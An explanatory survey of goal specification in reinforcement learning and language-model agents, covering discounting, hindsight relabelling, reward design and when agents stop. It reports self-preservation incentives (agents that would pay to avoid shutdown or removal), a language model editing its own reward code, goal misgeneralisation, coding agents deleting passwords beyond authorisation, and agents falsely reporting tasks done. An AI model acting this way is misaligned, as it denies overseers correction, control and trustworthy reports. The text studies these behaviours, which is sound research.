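Conversely, Hansen describes how any discounted problem can be rewritten as a stochastic shortest path problem. The designer adds a terminal state that every step leads to with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does. The designer then multiplies the other transition probabilities by γ and treats rewards as negative costs.

The agent now collects the reward at step t only if the process is still running, which has probability γᵗ. Its expected undiscounted total therefore equals the discounted return it had before. With γ = 0.9, the process lasts 1/(1 − γ) = 10 steps on average, so if the five-cell robot starts in cell 4 and stays there, it collects an average of 10 units, the same value the Bellman equation gave.

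The equivalence is exact for every policy, so results about shortest path problems carry over to discounted ones. Every policy is proper in the new problem, because the process ends with probability 1 whatever the agent does. Results about discounted problems do not always carry over to shortest path problems, because an improper policy can have an infinite total cost, whereas a discounted sum of bounded costs is always finite.

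Every policy reaches the terminal state, and no policy can bring it closer or put it off. On its own, the goal of reaching that state would rank all policies equally, so the agent's preferences come entirely from the costs along the way. This is why the translation doesn't show that an agent with discounted rewards is really trying to reach the terminal state.

A small change to the construction does give a meaningful target. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that when the process ends in a state with reward r, the agent moves to a "win" state with probability r and to a "lose" state otherwise. The probability of winning is then (1 − γ) times the expected discounted return, so maximising one also maximises the other. For the five-cell robot, winning means being in cell 4 when the process ends. From cell 0, the best policy wins with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656, one tenth of the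 value of 6.56 in the original table. The robot's discounted reward-sum goal is thus equivalent to the target-state goal of being in cell 4 at a random moment that it can't predict or influence.

The equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence when the process ends. Suppose the robot actually has a 10% chance of breaking down at each step, and a repair would halve that chance. If the robot is in cell 4 and maximises its undiscounted total, the repair raises its expected reward from 10 units to 20, which gives it a strong reason to make the repair. A robot that never breaks down but discounts its rewards by 0.9 also has a value of 10 in cell 4, but it gains nothing from the repair. The two robots behave identically in the original corridor, but if shutdown is one of the ways the process can end, only the first has a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

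## How learning uses each kind of goal, and what goal results

A learned agent may act on a different goal from the one its designer wrote down, although the comparisons so far have assumed that the two are the same. Training uses the written goal to adjust a policy, and the finished policy then runs without that goal. The way the goal is written affects how fast the policy improves, which is a separate question from what the finished policy pursues.

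### Making the target an input

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy for one reward function. *Goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning trains a policy π(a | s, g) that takes both the state and the target g as inputs, so the same policy can move the five-cell robot to cell 4 on one run and to cell 1 on the next. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal for such an agent as a compact description paired with a function that measures progress towards it. The description can be coordinates, a picture of the finished scene or a sentence like "find a red object or a wooden one". The agent faces a family of MDPs that differ only in their reward functions.

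The designer still has to choose an encoding. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, use a version of time at target, in which the value of a policy is the discounted share of its time that it spends there:

(1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = g).

With γ = 0.9 and cell 4 as the target, the best policy from cell 0 scores 0.656. As calculated earlier, this is also the probability that the robot is in cell 4 when the process ends at a random moment. The target can specify only part of the state. Wang and colleagues allow a function that keeps, for example, the agent's position and drops everything else, so that every state with the right position counts as success.

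### Hindsight relabelling

If the only reward comes on arrival, an untrained agent may go a very long time without any. *Hindsight experience replay*, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, gets useful examples out of failed attempts:

1. The agent tries to reach a target g, and the program stores each step with its state, action, next state and target.
2. The program picks a state g′ that the agent did reach during the attempt.
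3. It stores a second copy of the steps with g′ as the target and works out the rewards again.
4. The learning algorithm trains on both copies.

Suppose the five-cell robot sets out for cell 4. It moves right twice, stays put once, moves right again and runs out of time in cell 3. The last column of the table shows what it can learn from the second copy if arrival earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9.

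| Move | Reward with target 4 | Reward with target 3 | Learned value with target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| stay in 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The second copy is accurate, because where a move leads doesn't depend on where the robot was trying to go. But the algorithm must be able to learn about one target from actions chosen for another, as *Q-learning* can. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves that estimate towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. The relabelled attempt still contains no example of reaching cell 4, so it helps with cell 4 only if the learner generalises from one target to another. A neural network can do this because the target is one of its inputs.

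*Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) describes a simpler method, goal-conditioned behavioural cloning, which learns by imitation. It treats each recorded action as the correct way to reach a state that came later in the same history. In the example above, it would learn that staying put in cell 2 is as good a way to reach cell 3 as moving right. Q-learning gives staying put a value of 0.90 and moving right a value of 1.00.

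Imitation also does not separate luck from skill. Suppose a risky action reaches the target 10% of the time and a safe one always does, and the records contain 100 risky attempts and 5 safe ones. Then 10 risky attempts and all 5 safe ones reach the target. A clone trained on these 15 successes takes the risky action two thirds of the time, so it fails in 60% of its own attempts.

Relabelling with a complete state also makes the goal too specific, because the agent then has to reproduce details nobody cares about. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* relabels with sets of states instead, returning to the original definition of a target-state goal.

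### Reward at the goal or a cost per step

When there is only one target, the way it is encoded can greatly affect how long an agent takes to find it. Koenig and Simmons studied Q-learning in worlds where an action taken in a given state always has the same result and the agent starts without a map. All the agent's estimates start at 0, and it always takes the action with the highest estimate.

If the only reward is 1 on arrival, every estimate stays at 0 until the agent first arrives, so it has nothing to guide it and may move at random. In a corridor where one action moves the robot forward and the other sends it back to the start, the robot has to pick "forward" n times in a row to get through n cells. If it picks at random, this takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps on average, which is 30 steps for four cells and about 2.1 million for twenty.

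If each step instead gives a reward of −1, taking an action lowers its estimate below 0, and actions the agent hasn't tried look better. The agent therefore explores systematically without being programmed to. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) summarises the bounds. The time can grow exponentially with the number of states when the reward is at the goal, but with a reward of −1 per step it grows at most in proportion to |A||S|², the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For the twenty-cell corridor, that product is 882.

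Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, state the bound as n³ for n states, since a state has at most n actions if each leads to a different state. They also show that no algorithm that starts without a map can improve on this growth rate in the worst case, because in one world any such algorithm may need about n³/6 steps. Building a map while exploring still helps in some worlds. In one, Q-learning can need about n³/16 steps, while a learner that remembers the map needs about 3n²/8.

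With discounting, the two rewards rank policies in the same way, as in the two-route example, but they differ in how the starting estimates compare with the true values. When every step has a negative reward, a starting estimate of 0 is too high, and this makes the agent explore. Koenig and Simmons found that changing the starting estimates instead of the rewards also makes the problem tractable. So neither a target-state goal nor a reward for arrival is enough by itself to cause the slow learning.

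Sowerby and colleagues repeated the comparison on a row of 60 states with γ = 0.95, and the agent with a penalty per step again learned faster. The gap in value between the best action and the next best was 0.0024 with the reward at the goal and 0.0485 with the penalty per step. Because the second gap is about 20 times as large, errors in the value estimates are less likely to make the agent choose the wrong action. Adding rewards for subgoals along the row sped up learning if the rewards rose towards the goal. Giving every subgoal the same reward made learning slower than giving none, even though the best policy was unchanged.

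### Minimum-time rewards on robots

These bounds are for agents that keep a separate estimate for every state and action. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested a cost per step with neural networks. They trained a simulated two-joint arm to bring its fingertip to a randomly placed target, using three sets of rewards:

| Version | Reward for each step | When the run ends |
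|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 in the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | after 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 in the target, otherwise 0 | after 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | when the fingertip is in the target and almost still |

Learning was fastest with the guiding reward and slowest and most erratic with the minimum-time reward. But after training, the minimum-time policies were the best, reaching the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard version, which has a smaller target. On the hard version, they even earned more guiding reward than the policies trained on that reward.

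The minimum-time policies also stayed in the target longer, even though their training runs ended on arrival and staying was never rewarded. This is probably because they had to arrive almost at rest, which the other policies struggled to do. The comparison therefore varies the target as well as the reward, and the stricter target may explain some of the advantage.

A penalty for each step gives a network no useful signal until it reaches the target by accident. Vasan and colleagues suggest checking in advance that an untrained policy reaches the target at least 10 times in 20,000 steps. The time limit on each attempt affects how often it does. An untrained Franka robot arm reached the target an average of 13.0 times with a 6-second limit but only 7.8 times with a 30-second limit. A long limit gives the arm more time to find the target, but it can also leave the arm stuck somewhere uninformative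 for longer.

The time limit doesn't change the goal, because penalties carry over when an attempt times out. If three attempts each time out after 100 steps and incur a penalty of 20 for resetting the arm, and a fourth succeeds in 25 steps, all four count as one run with a return of −385. If a timeout ended the run, the penalty for failure would never exceed 100, so a shorter limit would reduce that penalty and change the task.

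With limits chosen this way, four real robots learned to reach targets from camera images after 1.1 to 4.4 hours of experience. Vasan and colleagues compared the rewards on two robot arms, where the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than the guided ones but again stayed on target longer.

### Recent results in reaching goals

Wang and colleagues trained agents without demonstrations or external reward. Their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains a network to distinguish states that came later in the same history from states in other histories. The network's score for a state, an action and a target indicates how likely the agent is to reach the target, and the policy learns to choose actions with high scores.

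Most reinforcement learning uses networks of two to five layers, but Wang and colleagues tested up to 1,024. Agents with networks of up to 64 layers stayed near their targets for 2 to 5 times as many steps as agents with four layers in robot-arm tasks, over 20 times as many in long mazes, and over 50 times as many in tasks with a simulated humanoid. Adding layers often improved performance in jumps. The humanoid fell or threw itself at the target with four layers, walked upright with 16, and learned to get over a wall in its way with 256.

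In another test, agents trained only on targets up to 3 units away, and those with the deepest networks sometimes reached a target about 6 units away around a wall. Extra depth helped little when the agent learned from a fixed set of recordings instead of its own attempts.

Other methods have since done well with recordings. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports a success rate of 93% for its method in tests with a simulated humanoid in a giant maze, compared with 79% for the next best method. Seven of the 13 other methods scored 5% or less.

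Targets can also direct an agent's exploration. In *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026) send the agent first to a subgoal at the edge of the region it knows, then towards the main target. To find that edge, they give a state visited N times a familiarity of N/(N + 1) and multiply these values along the path. A path through five states with nine visits each scores 0.9⁵ = 0.59. They exclude subgoals whose score is too high, because the agent has little more to learn there. The agent outperformed leading alternatives at the main task and at reaching arbitrary states.

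On physical robots, *Humanoid-DART* (2026) combines relabelling with gradually harder tasks. It starts from as few as four demonstrations of a humanoid moving an object and extends them to new target positions, which a real humanoid robot then achieved. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) gives its agent a task description and three pictures of the finished task, but no examples of the actions needed. On eleven tasks for robot arms with dexterous hands, it succeeded 99.5% of the time on average, counting only the best session for each task. A typical session may do worse. The best earlier published result was 65.3%, and the standard methods in the comparison each trained on 100 demonstrations per task.

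A high success rate doesn't show what guides a policy's actions. Wang and colleagues examined the scores their networks gave to different positions in a maze where the agent has to start by moving away from the target. The four-layer network gave high scores to positions near the start because they were close to the target in a straight line, despite the wall between them. The 64-layer network's scores followed the route through the maze. Both networks had the same training objective, but the shallow one had in effect learned to score positions by their straight-line distance to the target.

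### Reward as training signal and as aim

Many reinforcement learning programs adjust the policy directly. In the simplest version, the program runs the policy, adds up the return R, and changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a | s)

for each action a taken in a state s, where α is a small step size. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. A large return therefore strengthens the actions that came before it. The reward is a multiplier in this formula and not an input to the policy. If someone deletes the reward function after training, the five-cell robot will still go to cell 4.

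This suggests that reward measures success during learning, while the trained agent pursues target states. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, go further and argue that agents trained this way will usually not aim at reward at all.

The claim becomes testable if two things can trigger the robot's reward, a sensor in cell 4 and a switch in a side room. An agent that aims at reward would choose the switch over cell 4 if it could have only one, whereas an agent that aims at cell 4 would go there even with the sensor turned off.

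The argument starts from the update formula. If the robot never tried the switch in training, no update has strengthened going to it. Theorems guarantee that Q-learning finds the policy with the highest return only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which no agent in a large world does. Training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as being in cell 4 or at the right-hand end of the corridor. Finally, a robot that already aims at cell 4 and understands its own training has a reason to avoid the switch, because pressing it would train the robot to press it again.

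The conclusion doesn't apply to a program that predicts future rewards and picks the plan with the largest total, because such a program is built to aim at reward, however it was trained.

An agent that keeps learning while it works has to weigh the options it knows against the chance of finding better ones, and it seems to need a common scale of value to do this. Many neuroscientists think that animals compare options on such a scale. This argument gives reward a larger role than strengthening habits, but the states an agent pursues could still be something other than reward.

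Another reply is that reward may be the only thing an agent's many training tasks have in common. Every task would then strengthen a tendency to seek reward, while only one would strengthen a tendency to seek cell 4. Language models raise a further difficulty because they are trained on text about reinforcement learning before their own begins. They can reason early on about how a task will be scored, and training can strengthen that reasoning if it leads to more reward. The argument from the update formula can't rule this out, so experiments are needed. Their outcome matters for the power-seeking theorems, because a theorem about policies with the highest return may not describe a policy that pursues something else.

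### When training fits more than one goal

If two goals require the same actions throughout training, an observer can't tell from the agent's behaviour there which one it has learned. The same problem arose with the thermostat that had two possible cost functions, and in both cases the remedy is to change the conditions and observe how the system behaves.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. The reward function had been correct, since it gave reward only for collecting the coin. This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*: an agent keeps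 its abilities in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal.

In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests gave reward. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to collect every one. When keys became plentiful, the agent kept collecting more than it could use, as if keys were the goal rather than a means of opening chests.

These experiments support the view that agents don't automatically pursue reward, but they don't show that agents never do. The agents were small networks with no knowledge of how they were trained. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested a language model that could find out how it was trained. They first trained it on a series of tasks where it could raise its score dishonestly, for example by flattering the user or altering a checklist. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward,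 which it had not had in training. It edited the code to increase its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model trained only to be helpful did so in none of 100,000.

The rate is low, about 0.14%, and the researchers had designed the earlier tasks to reward cheating. But the model had generalised from getting a good score on particular tasks to changing the score itself, as one would expect if training had strengthened some reasoning about reward.

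### People's feedback mixes ends with means

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. The reward itself can also be wrong, especially when a program infers it from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. An assistant that looks for healthier ice cream helps her only in the second case.

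A common way to learn a reward is to show people two short clips of behaviour, ask which is better, and find the rewards that best explain their answers. The usual model assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. Marklund and colleagues point out that people also consider where each clip leaves the agent. In their model, a clip's appeal is its total reward plus the value of its last state. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is σ(d), where d is the first clip's appeal minus the second's and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

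Suppose a person watches two clips of the five-cell robot, one in which it moves from cell 2 to cell 1 and one in which it moves from cell 2 to cell 3. Neither move earns any reward, but cell 1 has a value of 7.29 and cell 3 has a value of 9.00. The person prefers the move to cell 3 with probability σ(9.00 − 7.29) = σ(1.71) = 0.85. A program built on the assumption that preferences depend only on rewards will estimate that a step in cell 3 earns 1.71 more than a step in cell 1, although both earn nothing.

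Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in general. When the data are unlimited and consist of pairs of single moves that connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. In their three-state world, maximising the learned reward again keeps the agent at the instrumental goal.

They expect similar failures in more complex environments. Ibarz and colleagues had already found an example in 2018 in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The reward learned from human feedback was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In another game, Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth under a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect.

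If people's answers reveal value, a designer could use the learned function as an estimate of value or as a potential function for reward shaping, rather than as a reward to add up. This works only to the extent that people estimate value accurately, and it doesn't recover what they want for its own sake.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Users of a language-model agent usually state its goal in words, either as a target state ("make all the tests pass") or as a quantity to increase. The agent can then pursue that goal more or less fully. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards the goal it is given. This definition separates a model that can't do a task from one that could do it but doesn't fully try.

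Their tasks involve building with blocks, and some require the model to estimate the blocks' heights from unreliable measurements. They test the necessary skills separately, such as measuring and planning, and use the results to predict how well the model would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully. The model can fall short of that prediction, for example by taking fewer measurements than it could. Most models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short to some extent. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts urging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference.

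A model may also start with the stated goal and later drift from it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing objectives over long runs. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with the models' growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text as that text got longer.

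Both studies used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so their scores are out of date. Their methods also take the stated goal as given, so a model could score low on either test because it pursued a different goal with full effort or because it had no stable goal.

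## What the agent does after the goal is reached

When the five-cell robot arrives in cell 4, its designer may have arranged for any of four things to happen:

| On arrival | Later rewards | Best behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends | none | none, because the robot takes no more actions |
| The robot keeps running, but nothing more counts | 0 whatever it does | anything |
| The robot has to hold its position | 1 for each step in cell 4 | stay |
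| The robot gets a new target | 1 for each new target it reaches | go to the new target |

A designer can produce any of these behaviors with either a target-state goal or a reward-sum goal, so knowing the form of the goal is not enough to predict what the agent will do after it succeeds.

### When nothing more counts

*Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (Bagaria, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) encodes goals as discounted arrival by giving each step its own discount factor. The factor is above 0 until the step that achieves the goal, where it is 0, so rewards after that step don't count. A designer can turn any yes-or-no test into such a goal by choosing a discount factor for the steps before success.

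A task can end in the mathematics while the agent keeps running. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains that researchers commonly treat an ending as a move into a terminal state with zero reward. A robot that keeps running after its rewards stop also gets zero reward forever, so its return is the same, even though it can still knock things over.

Every policy it could follow after arrival has a return of 0, so they all tie. The target-state version ties as well, because a history that has satisfied "eventually be in cell 4" still satisfies it whatever comes next. Neither form predicts what the robot will do, which depends on how its program chooses between equally good actions. Suppose that someone puts a glass down in cell 2 after the robot has passed, and that moving into a wall leaves the robot where it is:

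| Rule for ties | What the robot does after arrival | The glass |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first action on the list, "left" | drives to cell 0 and keeps pushing against the wall | breaks |
| Pick at random | wanders, spending a fifth of its time in each cell on average | breaks sooner or later |
| Repeat the last action | pushes against the wall next to cell 4 | survives |
| Use the least energy | stays put | survives |

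When there is a tie, even a very small reward can also completely determine what the robot does. If the designer added 0.001 for each step in cell 2, the robot would still go straight to cell 4, because it would lose far more reward than that by delaying. After arriving, it would go back to cell 2 and stay there.

A learned policy may have no explicit rule for ties. If every training run ended on arrival, training never adjusted the policy for what comes afterwards. If someone then leaves the robot switched on, its behaviour depends on how its network happens to generalise.

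### Holding the target

Now suppose that an agent earns 1 for each step at its target and has a discount factor of 0.99. At each step, there is a 1% chance that something removes it for good, after which it earns nothing. Its value V at the target satisfies

V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V,

so V = 1 / (1 − 0.9801) = 50.3. If the agent could guard itself completely, its value would be 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If guarding cost a share c of its income, the value would be 100(1 − c), which is more than 50.3 as long as c is below about 0.497. The agent would therefore give up almost half its income for protection.

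How much it would give up depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Value unguarded | Value guarded | Largest share of income it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 1,000 | 91% |

An agent that gets a single reward on arrival would give up none of it to avoid removal afterward, because removal doesn't reduce the reward it has already received. It has a small reason to protect itself on the way. From four steps away, the chance of removal before it arrives is about 4%, so it would give up at most about 4% of its reward for protection.

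This difference comes from having to stay at the target, and it appears with target-state goals too. Suppose the goal is to be in cell 4 at each of the next 100 steps, and the robot maximises its probability of success. With the same 1% risk at each step, its probability of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, without protection and 100% with it. Since only success counts, the robot would choose protection whatever its other drawbacks, as long as it could stay in cell 4.

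A supply of new targets has a similar effect, even if each one gives a reward only once. Suppose the agent reaches a new target every five steps and receives a reward of 1 each time. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same risk of removal, its value is 9.5 unguarded and 19.4 guarded, so it would again give up about half its reward to be guarded. This assumes the return carries over from one target to the next. If the designer scores each target as a separate run, the agent has no reason to protect its ability to reach later ones.

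### Achievement goals, maintenance goals and when to drop them

Researchers who design programming languages for software agents distinguish *achievement goals*, which are about bringing a condition about, from *maintenance goals*, which are about keeping it true. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, express both in temporal logic, along with two variants of maintenance:

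| Goal | Condition on the history | Example for the five-cell robot |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | eventually p | get to cell 4 at least once |
| Maintenance | always p | be in cell 4 at every step |
| Maintenance for a limited time | p until q | stay in cell 4 until a bell rings |
| Reactive maintenance | whenever p is false, p is true again eventually | go back to cell 4 after a push |

Agents with a reactive maintenance goal fix problems only after they occur. Such a robot wouldn't spend resources in advance to prevent its permanent removal, even though removal would leave it unable to make the repair. A planner that maximised the probability of satisfying the same formula would guard against removal, because removal would leave p false forever. The same written goal can therefore produce different behaviour, depending on whether the program reacts to problems or plans ahead.

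In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, gave an influential account of when an agent can drop a goal. In their theory, an agent has a *persistent goal* p if three things are true:

- It believes that p is false now.
- It has chosen to make p true later.
- It won't give up this choice until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent keeps a goal p until it believes that p is true or that p will never be true. Either belief forces it to drop the goal. Having the goal requires believing that p is currently false, so an agent that believes p is true no longer has the goal. An agent that believes p will never be true can't choose p, because the theory allows agents to choose only futures they consider possible. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe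 this kind of commitment as fanatical. They contrast it with Cohen and Levesque's relativized commitment, which also lets the agent drop the goal under another specified condition, such as the user cancelling the request.

An agent can have p as a persistent goal only if it believes p is false, so maintaining a condition that is already true can't be a persistent goal. The designer can get around this by making p a statement about a whole period, such as "the room has been at 20°C for the entire hour", which isn't true until the hour is over.

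The same requirement caused a problem with repeated actions. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, discuss Munindar Singh's objection that an agent that has just done something can't intend to do it again straight away, because it believes it has already done it. They solve this by attaching each intention to an expected result. A lumberjack can then intend a second chop because it should make a deeper cut than the first.

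Dropping a goal doesn't determine what the agent does next. In the general design that van Riemsdijk and colleagues propose, an agent makes plans for its active goals and acts on them, and it may also have suspended goals. When it drops a goal, it can take up a suspended one. If it has none, it makes no new plan and does nothing. This is a fairly safe rule for breaking ties, but it comes from the way the program works, not from the goal.

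### Time limits and real endings

Training runs often stop at a time limit so that the agent can start again from somewhere else. Pardo and colleagues distinguish limits that are part of the task, like the length of a football match, from limits that exist only to give the agent more varied experience.

If a time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains. In one example, an agent in state A can stay there for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, where every further step gives a reward of -1. The best policy is to wait in A until the last step and then jump. An agent that doesn't know how much time remains can do no better than always stay in A.

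If the time limit exists only for training, treating it as a real ending gives the agent the wrong values. A learning program normally updates its estimate towards r + γV(s′), as Q-learning does. After a real ending it uses r alone, because no more reward follows. After a training limit it should still use r + γV(s′), because the task would have continued.

Treating a time limit as an ending can make an agent leave a target state where it should stay. Suppose the five-cell robot receives a reward of 1 per step in cell 4, with a discount factor of 0.9, and cell 4 has an exit that gives a reward of 3 once and ends the run. Staying is worth 10, so the robot should stay. But if half of its recorded steps in cell 4 run into the time limit, and the program treats these as endings, its estimate of the value of staying satisfies V = 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V. This gives V = 1.82, which is less than 3, so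 the robot takes the exit.

Pardo and colleagues also use a small grid world to show how an agent's behaviour depends on its treatment of a time limit. The agent can earn 50 in one corner or 20 in the opposite one. Each move subtracts 1, and the run stops after three steps. A standard learner heads for the nearest goal even when it can't get there in time. A learner that receives the remaining time as an input stays put in those cases. A learner that treats the limit as only a feature of training always goes for the 50.

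They found similar differences in a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When the time limit was part of the task and the robot knew the time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, and would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. When it trained in runs of only 200 time steps but the program didn't treat the limit as the end of the task, it learned to hop for at least a million time steps.

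The same correction helped in a task with an endless supply of targets, where a simulated ball pushes a cube to a marked position, earns a reward of 1, and then gets a new position. Training runs lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent whose program handled the 50-step limit correctly reached far more targets than the standard agent.

### Adding a constant to every reward

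Adding a constant to the thermostat's reward left the best policy unchanged because the run couldn't end. If a run can end, the constant can change the ranking of policies, because the agent collects the constant only until the run ends. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that the effect can be drastic.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" studies theoretical agents too powerful for any computer to run, and defines death as receiving no more observations and taking no more actions. For an agent that maximises expected reward, this is equivalent to entering a terminal state with a reward of 0. The paper proves that an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death if all rewards are zero or more and some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative,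 the agent takes such an action whenever it can.

In the guarding example, the agent's value at the target was 50.3 unguarded and 100 guarded. If the designer subtracts 2 from every reward, each step at the target earns −1, and the values become −50.3 and −100. The preference reverses, because guarding now lowers the agent's value and immediate removal, worth 0, is the best outcome. If the designer subtracts 1 instead, every step earns 0 and the agent is indifferent.

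The designer can avoid this by modelling removal as an explicit state and applying the same change to its reward. Subtracting 2 from the reward in every state then lowers every policy's return by 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200, so the agent's preference for protection does not change. Its preference about removal depends on how the reward per step during operation compares with the reward per step after removal.

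Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They acknowledge that an agent trying to destroy itself would also be a safety risk.

They also found that an agent that learns about risk from experience can come to underestimate it, because the agent never observes its own death and each step it survives makes a safe world look more likely. Suppose the agent in the guarding example starts out thinking that a 1% risk per step and no risk are equally likely. After surviving 300 steps without protection, it assigns a probability of only about 5% to the risk, even if the risk is real. It would then give up much less for protection. An agent that avoids the danger from the start gets no evidence about the risk, so its belief in the risk doesn't change.

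### When language-model agents stop

A coding agent built on a language model usually gets a target state in words, such as a working fix for a bug. The run normally ends when the agent submits its work, so the agent has to judge when it has finished. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines two ways of getting this wrong. In a *termination miss*, the agent keeps acting after giving its final answer. In *premature termination*, it stops before meeting the required conditions.

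Agents often continue long after their work is correct. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after each step of a run and later checked every version with tests the agent never saw. In their main comparisons, a median of 35–60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct version. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct fix by step 9 and then took another 10 steps. GPT-6 Luna took another 6.

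Much of this extra work is reasonable, since the agent couldn't see the tests and had to find its own evidence that the fix worked. Running tests and other checks took 48–63% of the extra steps, and looking through the code took another 15–29%. But in 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and submitted code that failed.

Agents often stop too early in longer tasks. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle cases on behalf of patients, recorded 1,053 incomplete runs. In 744 of them (71%), the agent declared that it had finished while required work was still open. Many agents had not identified the remaining work. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a verified route through each case, its success rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5%.

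*SkillHorizon* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 78.6% of short tasks but only 8.1% of the longest ones. In most of its failures on the longest tasks, it gave a final answer with less than a quarter of the work done and more than half of its allowance unused. Changing the software around GPT-5.6 Sol raised its success rate on 50 finance tasks from 18% to 84% and cut the number of unsuccessful final answers from 38 to 8. The model and the tasks were the same, so the form of the goal alone can't explain early stopping.

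Reaching a target state and recognising that it has been reached are separate skills. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in simulated houses, where each agent saw only camera images and had to report the result at the end. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, each reached the required state in about 40% of runs. Doubao also reported it correctly in 37.1% of runs, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%, often because it carried on until it ran out of steps. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 more often made the opposite mistake of reporting something that wasn't true.

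The difficulty persists in newer models. In the robot tasks of *CodeActionBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ended 96% of its attempts itself when it ran in OpenAI's Codex software, and Claude Opus 5 ended 72% itself in Claude Code.

An agent can also do more than the user asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to tidy a folder that contains junk, project files and the only copy of some important passwords. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the passwords. If the goal is only that the junk should be gone, a history that keeps the passwords and one that deletes them are equally successful. This is the same kind of tie as with the glass in cell 2, except that the damage can happen before the agent reaches the target.

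In paired tests, Claude Code went beyond what the user had authorised in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't spell out those limits, and in none when it did. The choice of product mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product, and the rates were lowest in OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) found mostly mild behaviour in three more recent models. They cut real coding sessions off partway and had another model take over from the user. On a scale from 1 to 10, average overeagerness was between 1.38 and 1.53, and about 70% of the 900 runs got the lowest score. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Qu and colleagues, who selected scenarios in which a reckless agent would do more damage than a cautious one.

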